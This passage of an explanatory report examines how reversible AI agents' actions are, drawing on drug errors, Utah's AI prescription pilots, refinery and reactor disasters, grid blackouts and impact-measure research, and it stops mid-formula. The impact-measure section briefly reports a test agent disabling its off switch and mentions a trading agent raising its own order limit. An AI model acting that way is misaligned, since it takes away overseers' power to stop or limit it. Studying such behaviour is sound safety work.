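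Anaesthetists routinely give vecuronium to patients on a ventilator, and the drug sugammadex can reverse it within minutes, so the mistake was compensable in principle. But the undo window was the few minutes a brain can survive without oxygen, and the mistake took several times as long to detect.

The inspectors found that the hospital's procedures did not specify how staff should monitor patients after giving high-risk drugs. The hospital had also failed to report the death to the state as required. CMS judged that patients were in immediate jeopardy and threatened to end Medicare payments until the hospital submitted an acceptable plan of correction. In 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and she received three years' probation.

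Hospitals allow overrides because waiting for a pharmacist's approval can kill a patient in an emergency. In this case the pharmacist had already approved the right drug, so the override saved no time that mattered. A hospital that gives an agent access to such a drug cabinet could allow overrides only for a stated emergency and require monitoring of the patient each time.

### When waiting does the harm

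Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the best-studied case in which delaying an order may itself be the irreversible mistake. New York State required its hospitals to follow sepsis protocols, which gave researchers consistent records of when treatment started. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour and colleagues, 2017) analysed 49,331 patients at 149 of those hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 3% to 6%). About 23% of the patients died, so 4% higher odds correspond to roughly seven more deaths per thousand patients for each hour of delay.

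Delaying antibiotics is most dangerous for the sickest patients with sepsis. *The Timing of Early Antibiotics and Hospital Mortality in Sepsis* (Liu et al., 2017) covers 35,000 patients at 21 emergency departments in California. An hour's delay was associated with an absolute increase in mortality of 0.3 percentage points in sepsis without organ failure, but 1.8 points in septic shock, in which blood pressure collapses.

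Both studies looked back at ordinary care, where doctors do not choose at random whom to treat first. Patients with unusual symptoms may wait longer and also be harder to save. Randomised trials are less open to this problem. *Prehospital Antibiotics in the Ambulance for Sepsis* (Alam and colleagues, 2018), the largest such trial of early treatment, found no benefit. It assigned 2,698 Dutch patients to antibiotics in the ambulance or to usual care. The ambulance group received antibiotics about an hour and a half earlier, but 8% of each group died within 28 days. Few of these patients were in shock, so the trial does not contradict the finding for the sickest.

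When an agent flags possible septic shock, its antibiotic order should therefore not wait unread in a doctor's inbox. If the hospital wants a doctor to confirm the order, someone must be on duty to answer within minutes, and the request must pass to a second person if the first does not respond. For a stable patient who may not have a bacterial infection, waiting an hour for further tests does much less harm and may avoid an unnecessary drug.

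### Insulin without a confirmation step

Automated pumps have for years given insulin, a dangerous drug, without a person approving each dose. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first pump that adjusts background insulin automatically for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every five minutes, and an algorithm can then raise, lower or stop the flow, up to 288 times a day. Some later systems also give extra doses when they predict high glucose.

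Once insulin is under the skin, nobody can remove it. A rapid-acting dose peaks after an hour or more and keeps working for several hours, so stopping the pump does not immediately stop a fall in glucose. The patient can offset the dose by eating sugar. If the patient cannot swallow, another person can inject glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Every dose is therefore compensable if someone notices in time.

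An automated insulin pump makes small adjustments and gets a new glucose reading every five minutes, so its algorithm can start correcting an error before many doses have built up. An alarm warns of low glucose, and if the sensor fails, the pump returns to a preset rate. In most systems the patient still enters the carbohydrates in a meal, which usually calls for the largest dose. Patients have to manage their insulin either way, and doing it by hand often goes wrong.

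The results of *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown and colleagues, 2019) support the arrangement. The trial assigned 168 people to either an automated system or a sensor and a pump without automatic control. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% without it. Neither group had an episode of severe low glucose, but one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after a pump failure.

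The sensor is the weak point because the algorithm and the alarm both rely on it. A fast correction loop does not help if the sensor that should reveal an error is causing it. In November 2025, the manufacturer Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors gave falsely low readings, which can lead people to eat sugar or skip insulin they need. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths that might be connected with the fault.

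### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic handles prescription renewals. Federal and state laws normally limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but a state programme can waive Utah's own rules for a trial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms.

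A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system checks Surescripts, a national database, for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health. It then renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose, so an error like the one at UCSF could happen only if the existing prescription were already wrong.

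The agreement lists 192 drugs, among them blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants and contraceptives. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it still includes levothyroxine for the thyroid and the diuretic spironolactone, which doctors usually monitor with periodic blood tests.

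Renewals are a sensible place to start in terms of reversibility. The patient has taken the drug before, and each tablet is a separate dose, so someone who spots a mistake on day ten can prevent the other twenty doses of a 30-day supply. But the list also includes the anticoagulant apixaban, and stopping the tablets does not undo a brain haemorrhage in a patient who should no longer have been taking it. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed extra checks for apixaban and two other drugs that prevent clots. The system would ask about bleeding and planned procedures before each refill and send the case to a doctor if any answer was worrying. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the state prepared for its medical board, reports that one drug has come off the list but does not name it.

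Refusing a renewal also carries risks, since a patient with a new stent who runs out of clopidogrel may develop a clot. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for missing doses, and easier renewals would remove only some of those reasons. As a less drastic stopgap, Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last supplied.

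#### What the doctors review

Under the agreement, a doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases. If that is now the plan, the state has weakened the phase that was meant to test whether the system can work without prior approval.

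In the second phase, doctors review renewals afterwards instead of beforehand, so they can no longer prevent a mistake, only reduce how long it goes undetected. The agreement sets no deadline in days for this review. In the final phase, a monthly check could come after the patient has finished a 30-day supply, and at least 90% of renewals would get no routine review.

Doctronic does not alert the doctor who wrote the original prescription when its AI system renews it (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026), so that doctor may not notice the renewal, although it appears in Surescripts for anyone who looks. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of the company's doctors.

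#### Results and criticism

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second looked at the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. The 97% figure somewhat overstates the system's performance, because no second doctor checked the cases where the first agreed, so the extra review could only raise the figure. Both doctors also relied on the information the AI had collected, and neither could easily spot a question it should have asked.

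The system would therefore have renewed about two of every hundred requests that neither doctor approved as they stood. In the second phase, with one request from each of 1,000 patients, that would be around 22 prescriptions. Not all would be harmful. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, rates the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk" and records no serious safety incidents. However, even 250 patients without a serious incident would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, and in this phase doctors were there to stop bad renewals.

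The system sent the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers called 31% of those clinical escalations overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save some patients a wait, but the company would have to measure agreement again, because the 91% and 97% figures describe the system before any such change. Doctronic's own doctors produced these figures from a small sample, and the state has started an independent review.

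In a letter of 20 April, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board's head, Alan Smith, said that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state refused the next day, saying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every refill. This answers the board's objection only for the first phase, which the pilot was still in seven months after launch.

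Critics also object that the system often lacks the patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not a recent kidney test, a blood pressure reading or a note that a specialist stopped a drug. The state's office conceded that such information matters most in chronic illness, which the pilot treats. It still recommended encouraging access to records rather than requiring it, because many patients have no regular doctor and a requirement would exclude them.

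Financial compensation is also unsettled. The office found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed malpractice liability and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, and asked the company to lift both limits for renewals. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind such a system has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor. It is also unclear whether the system needs FDA approval as a medical device, a requirement that a state cannot waive.

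In September 2026, Utah went beyond renewals when Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the system can choose only preapproved treatments applied to the skin and does not handle severe acne. A patient whose skin reacts badly can usually stop the treatment and recover, so the harm from a wrong choice is small even though the AI has more freedom than Doctronic's. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that Nolla Health plans similar phases.

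| Doctors' review | Doctronic renewals, under the agreement | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every case, after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| A sample, after issue | 5–10% a month | 10% a month |

To advance, Nolla must reach 95% agreement with doctors, have no serious adverse events and obtain the state's written approval. The Doctronic agreement lists the measures to be tracked but sets no numerical threshold for any of them.

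### Agents that write hospital orders

Neither Utah system has to work out a dose, but agents on a hospital ward would have to, and researchers have tested this in simulated records. In *MedAgentBench* (2025), Jiang, Black, Geng and colleagues gave language models 300 tasks written by physicians, using the records of 100 patients. In one task, the agent had to look up a patient's potassium and, if it was low, calculate a replacement dose and order it along with a blood test for the next morning.

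The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 70% of the tasks. It succeeded in 85% of those that only required finding information, but in 54% of those that required an action such as placing an order. Not all the failures were dangerous, since answers in the wrong format also counted against a model. *MedAgentBench v2* (2025) reports that an agent built on GPT-4.1, with better instructions and tools, completed 91% of the tasks, and 98% once it could store lessons from earlier failures. Newer models are stronger still, so the 46% failure rate on actions does not indicate how often a current agent would fail.

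An agent that scored 98% and handled 1,000 tasks a day would still fail at about 20 of them, and the score does not measure how many of those failures would reach a patient. The researchers graded each order as the agent wrote it, without a pharmacist to query it or a nurse to refuse it. They also did not ask the agent to find and cancel a wrong order before anyone gave the drug.

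## Which plant control actions can be reversed

A valve or pump usually responds to a command within seconds, whereas a hospital order has to go through a pharmacist and a nurse before it reaches a patient. Someone can send the opposite command just as quickly, but whether that restores the plant depends on what has happened to the material in the pipes and vessels in the meantime.

### Control loops and process safety time

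Control loops run most of the equipment in a refinery or chemical plant. In each loop, a sensor takes a measurement, such as a vessel's temperature. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the value the operators want, and adjusts a valve or heater to close the gap. It typically repeats this about once a second.

An agent with access to a temperature control loop can change the setpoint and let the controller move the valve, or it can switch the loop to manual and position the valve itself. Changing the setpoint is usually easier to undo. If the agent then fails, the controller still holds the temperature at the last setpoint it received, whereas a valve in manual stays where it is while conditions change.

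After someone restores an old setpoint, many processes return to their earlier state quickly at first and then more slowly:

remaining deviation = initial deviation × e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since the correction and τ is the time constant, which is larger for processes that respond more slowly. After three time constants, about 5% of the deviation remains, so a vessel with a time constant of twenty minutes takes about an hour to recover. The formula fails close to a runaway, where heat from the reaction raises the temperature faster than the controller can lower it.

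The process safety time, counted from the failure to the hazardous event, limits how long a correction can take:

time to detect + time to decide + time to move the equipment + time for the process to respond < process safety time

Engineers often aim to use no more than half of the available time, since any of these estimates can be wrong. For an overfilling tank, the process safety time is roughly the free volume divided by the net inflow. A tank with 50 cubic metres of free space that gains 10 cubic metres an hour overflows in five hours. If an agent has already filled the tank until only 5 cubic metres are free, the same fault makes it overflow in half an hour. Pumping the liquid out would completely reverse the agent's filling, but until someone does that, there is only a tenth as much time to correct the next mistake.

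### From a setpoint to a release

The table ranks some typical actions by how hard they are to reverse, starting with the easiest.

| Action | What reversing it takes | What the plant loses anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Small setpoint change within the normal range | Restoring the old value and waiting for the process to settle | Some energy, perhaps a little product quality |
| Change of product grade | Changing back, which means a second transition | The material made during both transitions |
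| Shutdown | A restart, which can take hours or months | Production, and sometimes equipment |
| Feed or cooling change near a runaway | Enough cooling or venting before the reaction outruns both | Often the batch; if the correction comes too late, the reactor |
| Release of flammable or toxic material | Nobody can put it back; crews can only contain it and clean up | Whatever the material has already harmed |

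A grade change is a compensable action. When a plastics plant switches grades, the reactor still contains some material from the old grade, so for some hours the product meets neither specification. An agent that switches by mistake and then switches back makes off-grade material twice. The plant can usually sell this material at a discount, so the loss is known and bounded. If the agent is halfway through the change, finishing it and selling the unplanned grade may be cheaper than going back.

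An action's position in the table also depends on the state of the plant. Cutting the cooling water by 5% may have little effect on a cold vessel but may start a runaway reaction in a hot one. A permission therefore needs conditions on temperature, pressure and the stage of the batch, as well as on the valve and the size of the move.

### Texas City, 23 March 2005

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. It followed the start-up of a 170-foot tower that separated a liquid used in making petrol into lighter and heavier parts. The main account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

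The night crew put liquid into the bottom of the tower and left the rest of the start-up to the day shift. At 9:51 a.m. the day operator restarted the feed at about 20,000 barrels a day. The written procedure required liquid to flow out of the bottom at the same time, but he kept the outlet valve shut. After a confused exchange about which storage tanks were full, he believed he had been told not to send the heavier liquid to storage. He also wanted to keep the liquid level in the tower high, because losing the flow from the bottom could damage the furnace that heated the liquid.

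For the next three hours the tower filled while the level on his screen fell.

| Time | Actual level | Level on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 67 ft | 8.65 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 98 ft | 8.4 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 140 ft | 8 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 158 ft | 7.9 ft |

The level instrument was badly calibrated and covered only the bottom nine feet of the tower. It measured the level from the buoyancy of a submerged body, so once liquid covered that body, the reading depended on the liquid's density and fell as the liquid warmed. The operator expected the level to fall during heating, so the false reading looked right. A high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 that morning, but crews routinely filled the tower past the alarm level. A separate backup alarm had failed, and the operator took the lack of a second alarm as confirmation of the reading. The sight glass, a window for checking the level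 by eye, had been too dirty to read for years.

The flow readings could still have revealed the problem. They showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and about 4,100 leaving. Little or nothing was actually leaving, but even the difference between these readings showed the tower gaining about 660 barrels an hour. Over three hours that is about 2,000 barrels, more than half the tower's volume. The two readings were on different screens, and the system did not calculate the difference. The operator was also running two other units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

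At 12:41 the pressure in the tower rose to 33 pounds per square inch. The crew thought the bottom of the tower had overheated, as in earlier start-ups, and opened a vent. They then turned down the furnace and began to open the outlet valve. Liquid finally started to leave the tower at 12:59.

By then, opening the outlet was the wrong correction. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed from 126°F to 260°F in about nine minutes. The feed began to boil as it entered and pushed the liquid above it over the top of the tower. *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006) reports that BP's own investigators concluded the late outflow "made matters worse by introducing significant additional heat to the feed". They thought the crew should have shut down the furnace and closed the feed valve by that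 stage.

The right way to reverse the mistake therefore changed as the day went on. Soon after the feed restarted, opening the outlet would have been enough. By early afternoon, the crew needed to stop both the heat and the feed. Their last good opportunity probably came between 12:41, when the pressure rose, and 12:59, when the outflow began. The operators could see the high pressure and the lack of outflow, but the level reading was reassuring and none of them knew that the tower was overfull. Undoing the original step did not restore the original conditions, just as removing the new software had not at Knight.

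The tower overflowed at 1:14. Its relief valves opened as designed and sent the liquid to a vent stack open to the air. The stack overflowed about four minutes later, and the vapour exploded at 1:20. Operators had shut off the furnace fuel five seconds earlier, but nobody had stopped the feed.

The process safety time, from the restart of the feed to the overflow, was nearly three and a half hours. That was long enough for a person to calculate the flows by hand several times, but nobody noticed the error until near the end. The tower also had no safety instrumented system (a separate set of sensors and valves that stops a process automatically) to respond to a high liquid level.

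An agent that relied on the same level reading would have made the same mistake. One trained on the unit's history might have learned to overfill the tower. In 15 of the 19 start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the instrument's range, and only one had stayed within both the level range and the pressure limits. Managers had access to the computer records, but nobody had treated the earlier start-ups as abnormal.

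### T2 Laboratories, 19 December 2007

T2 Laboratories made a petrol additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor in Jacksonville, Florida. During its 175th batch the reactor burst, killing four people and injuring 32. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), a loss of cooling was the only credible cause.

Workers loaded all the ingredients for the step before heating began, including blocks of solid sodium. The operator died in the explosion, but he probably followed the usual sequence:

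- At 210°F the sodium had melted, and he started the mixer.
- At about 300°F he turned off the heating, because the reaction now produced enough heat to continue by itself.
- At about 360°F he started the cooling, which injected water into a jacket around the reactor.
- Above 390°F the sodium began to react with the solvent as well, releasing far more energy.

Cooling normally began only about 30°F below the temperature at which the much more dangerous reaction started. In laboratory tests of the recipe, that reaction raised the pressure by about 32,000 psi a minute. At that rate, it would take a little over two seconds for the pressure to exceed the 1,200 psi for which the reactor was originally built.

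At 1:23 p.m. the operator had a colleague call the company's two owners to report a cooling problem. They returned to the site, and one of them, a chemical engineer, went to the control room and then to the reactor. He told a worker he expected a fire, motioned employees away and went back to the control room. The reactor exploded at 1:33.

T2's staff could have brought the process back under control only while the temperature was below about 390°F. The call at 1:23 may have come before or after it passed that point. The control system displayed the temperature and pressure, and several alarms were sounding before the explosion. Unlike the crew at Texas City, T2's staff could see the problem developing, but they did not know how little time they had. One of the owners had developed the recipe in a one-litre laboratory reactor and never ran it above 380°F, about ten degrees below the point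 where the second reaction begins.

They also had few ways to intervene. In the reactor described at the start, closing the feed valve early can stop a runaway because much of the reactant is still outside. At T2, all the reactants were already inside and the heating was already off. An earlier version of the procedures included an instruction to open the water supply and a bypass fully if cooling failed, but the version in use had no emergency instructions. Even full flow might not have helped if the fault was a blocked pipe or a drain valve stuck open. The site had a backup water supply, but the operator could not use it immediately.

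Relieving pressure earlier could have been another way to save the reactor. It had a rupture disk, a metal plate that bursts to release pressure, set at 400 psi. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that a disk of any size at that setting would probably have failed to save the reactor once the second reaction began. A disk set at 75 psi would probably have opened during the first reaction and let the boiling liquid carry away heat.

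Someone could therefore have confidently reversed the process only much earlier, before the sodium melted. Until then, turning off the heater would have left a cold batch that had barely reacted. At 1:23, there might have been no effective action left for a person to approve. If an agent ran such a process, the useful time to require a person's confirmation would be before heating, when they could check that the cooling worked and the backup water was ready.

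T2's 174 batches without an explosion also proved little about what would happen when the cooling failed. Three of the first ten batches had heated up unexpectedly, one of them in an uncontrolled reaction. The company changed the recipe and carried on, and later made the batches a third larger without any documented study of the effect on cooling.

### Stopping is also an action

A safe state is the condition a plant goes to when control is lost or a process crosses a limit. Engineers often build it into the equipment. For example, a spring may close a fuel valve and open a cooling-water valve if the power or compressed air fails. Switching everything off is not always safe. T2's reactor needed more cooling water, and cutting power to the pumps in a plant like that could cause the runaway that the stop is meant to prevent.

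A plant that is stopped has to be started again. Amoco, which owned the Texas City refinery before merging with BP, reviewed 15 years of its data in 1996 and found that incidents were ten times as likely during start-ups as during normal operation. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, has put the figure at five times, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Both figures are old, but the pattern makes sense because during start-ups operators do more by hand, temperatures and levels change quickly, and instruments designed for steady running may be outside their range. BP's guidance described both start-ups and shutdowns as critical periods.

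An agent that stops a unit unnecessarily once a month adds twelve start-ups a year. Stopping this readily may still be justified if it prevents a serious accident, but any assessment of false alarms should include the risk of the restart as well as the lost production.

#### The Portland smelter

Some plants cannot stop for long without damage. An aluminium smelter passes a large electric current through rows of cells, called potlines, and this current also keeps their contents at around 960°C. The cells can withstand a short interruption, but after several hours the metal and the molten salt around it begin to freeze.

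This happened at Alcoa's smelter in Portland, Australia, on 1 December 2016, after a fault on a transmission line. One of the two circuits that normally linked Victoria and South Australia was already out of service for maintenance. The smelter had also arranged a separate outage that left it without a backup supply, according to the electricity market operator's report, *South Australia Separation Event, 1 December 2016* (AEMO, 2017). Each outage could presumably be reversed while the remaining line worked, but together they left the smelter dependent on that line.

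Alcoa's Portland aluminium smelter in Australia lost power for more than five hours. *Alcoa Portland to run at one-third capacity* (Judd, 2016) reported that Alcoa had shut one potline and that about 23% of the other was out of circuit. The company expected to run at less than a third of capacity for up to six months. Three weeks after the fault, output was still below 30% of capacity, according to Mining Weekly's *Alcoa says Australia aluminium smelter running at 30% capacity*.

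The same fault also cut off some customers in South Australia. The AER, the national energy regulator, records that they lost power at 12:16 a.m. and had it back by 1:45. Most homes returned to normal once the power was back, but the smelter could only begin repairs. An agent that manages electricity demand should therefore not treat all customers as equally easy to reconnect. It might safely interrupt a smelter for half an hour, but it would need a limit on the total duration, and a person would have to be sure that the power could come back in time.

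#### The Iberian blackout

A power grid can collapse much faster than operators can restore it. At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes this to several interacting factors, including oscillations, weak voltage control and rapid cuts in generator output. As voltages rose, generators in Spain disconnected one after another.

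Automatic protection disconnects a generator when the voltage is too high, because staying connected could damage it. Disconnecting can be the safe state for that generator and still make things worse for the grid, which loses its output and any help it was giving with voltage control. Anyone defining a safe state for an agent therefore has to consider what happens if many machines enter it at once.

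The collapse took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoration took most of a day because many power stations need electricity from outside before they can start. Operators first ran isolated "islands" around plants that can start without it (a black start), then joined the islands together. Some of the first attempts failed, and some lines disconnected repeatedly, according to the trade site Power Peak Digest. Eight islands were running in Spain by 15:30. Hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco also helped, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators.

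Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 Spanish time, almost 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at 04:00, almost 15½ hours after it. Spain's restoration took about 600 times as long as its collapse. A factory whose own process was damaged or left half-finished may have needed much longer to recover.

### What AI controllers may move

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system run part of a distillation column in a working plant for 35 days without interruption. The system used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and it learned on a simulator before it was connected to the plant. It adjusted valves to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification, while using as much waste heat as possible. Experienced operators had previously set the valves by hand because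 conventional controllers had not managed this task.

The trial was easier to reverse because the AI controlled one section of one column, the operators who had done the job before could take the valves back, and the plant's usual control system, with its own safety functions, stayed in place. In March 2023 ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the JSR business that ran the plant, formally adopted the system. The companies reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control and kept working as outdoor temperatures changed over the year. That is good evidence that the AI could handle normal variation, but a year of normal running provides little evidence about rare failures.

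Other AI systems have controlled more equipment. In 2023 the refiner ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks reported continuous operation of an AI system that adjusted 13 valves on a unit in Kawasaki that extracts butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that several of its AI agents were controlling the removal of acidic gases from natural gas at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. It reported savings of 10–15% in both steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs those gases. Using several agents complicates reversal because taking one out of service changes the conditions for the others.

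In 2018 Google described an AI system that controls cooling in its data centres. Every five minutes, the AI chooses new settings for the cooling equipment. The data centre's own control system then checks them against limits that operators deliberately set narrower than the equipment could tolerate. If the AI breaks a limit, or an operator switches it off, control returns gradually to fixed rules. An abrupt return to the old settings can itself disturb the equipment.

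Limits on each move also determine how far a mistaken AI can take a process before anyone notices:

maximum drift = largest permitted step × (detection lag / time between steps)

If an AI may change a temperature setpoint by 0.5°C every five minutes, and staff would notice a mistake within 40 minutes, the AI could move the setpoint by up to 4°C before they noticed. Engineers can then check whether the plant would recover from a 4°C error. If it would not, they can permit smaller steps, make the AI wait longer between them or find a way to notice mistakes sooner. The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of how long staff would take to notice a mistake, which at Texas City would have been more than three hours.

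In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The partners included the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, check that a task needs it, test and govern it properly, keep people in charge, and make sure the system can fail safely. They also warn against letting large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots and most current agents, make safety decisions in operational technology.

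The guidance is voluntary and does not rank plant actions by how reversible they are. The agencies warn that operators who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill, and they recommend that operators keep practising. This loss of skill is a problem for any plan that relies on operators to take over. At the JSR plant, operators could take back control of the valves in 2022 because they had been setting them by hand until the trial began. After several years of automatic control, a new operator may never have set them by hand.

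## Impact measures and how they score irreversibility

Staff at Knight and at Texas City learned how hard their mistakes were to undo only when they tried to undo them. An impact measure is a formula for estimating this beforehand, by scoring how much an action changes what can still be reached or achieved afterwards. Most impact measures come from research on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the distillation controller at the JSR plant.

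In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise a reward, which is a score defined by the designer, and is indifferent to whatever that score omits. A plant agent rewarded only for tonnes of product has no reason to avoid wearing out a pump or using up the free space in a tank. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot carrying a box across a room. Its designer would have to think of the vase in its path and everything else it might break. Written instructions for a language-model agent likewise omit side effects that their writer did not think of.

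An impact measure replaces that endless list with one general penalty:

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty

An impact measure adds a penalty that grows as the result gets further from a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. A penalty is more flexible than a ban because some tasks require irreversible actions. To treat an infection, for example, a hospital has to give drugs that it can't remove afterward.

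### States and reachability

A state is a description of everything relevant about a system at one moment, such as the level, temperature and valve positions of a tank. An action moves the system from one state to another. State y is reachable from state x if some sequence of actions leads from x to y. Krakovna and colleagues measure this with a number between 0 and 1:

R(x; y) = expected value of γ^N under the best plan

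N is the number of steps the plan takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor, no greater than 1, that makes slow returns count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the agent needs two steps, the reachability R is 0.9², or 0.81. If the agent can never reach y, R is 0. If γ is 1, the number of steps does not matter, and R is the probability that the agent ever reaches y.

The simplest impact measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state:

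unreachability penalty = 1 − R(s; b)

Here s is the current state and b is the baseline state. If b is the agent's starting state, this measure is plain reversibility. Its weakness is that it gives every irreversible action a score of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced to fix this, asks how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

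relative reachability penalty = (1/n) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For each of the n states x, the formula takes how reachable x is from the baseline and subtracts how reachable it is from the current state, then sums the results. The "max" means that only losses count, so making one state easier to reach does not cancel out the loss of another.

### A tank that nobody can refill

Suppose a full tank has one valve. Each opening releases a quarter of the tank's original contents, and nobody can put the liquid back. The tank therefore has five possible states, from full to empty. The baseline is the full tank, and γ is 1.

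| State | Reachable from the full tank | After one opening | After four openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-quarters full | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half full | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One-quarter full | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Unreachability penalty** | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| **Relative reachability penalty** | 0 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The difference affects what the agent does. Suppose its task requires at least one opening and earns a reward of 1, but emptying the tank is slightly quicker and earns 1.1. For simplicity, the penalty counts once, at the end. Under the unreachability penalty, one opening is worth 1 − λ and emptying the tank is worth 1.1 − λ. The agent empties the tank if λ is below 1.1 and does nothing if λ is above 1.1, and no value of λ makes it prefer a single opening.

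Under relative reachability, opening the valve once is worth 1 − 0.2λ and emptying the tank is worth 1.1 − 0.8λ. The agent therefore opens the valve just once if λ is between about 0.17 and 5.

Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, where an agent had to push a box out of its way. The quickest route left the box stuck in a corner. A slightly longer route left it movable, but the agent ended up on the other side of the box and could not restore the exact starting arrangement. The unreachability penalty was therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent took the quickest. It took the longer route when the penalty was based on relative reachability instead.

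### Attainable utility and future tasks

Reachability treats every state as equally worth keeping. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to achieve goals instead. They assume that the designers have probably got the reward wrong and will correct it later. Until then, the agent should avoid damaging its ability to pursue whatever the corrected reward turns out to be. Nobody knows that reward yet, so the method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary goals in its place:

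penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

reward with penalty = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s. Q_i(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing. Dividing by the total under inaction keeps the penalty on a similar scale whatever units the goals use.

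The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains in options as well as losses. An agent that stops its operators from switching it off loses no options and gains many, so a penalty on losses alone would miss it. In a test with an off switch, the agent disabled the switch under both relative reachability and a losses-only version of attainable utility. It left the switch alone under the full version, which looked several steps ahead. A trading agent that raised its own order limit would be a similar case. But the full version also penalises useful gains.

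The future tasks approach, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) set out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same place afterwards. It gives the agent a bonus for keeping those later tasks possible:

bonus = λ × D × Σ F(i) × E[γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(b))]

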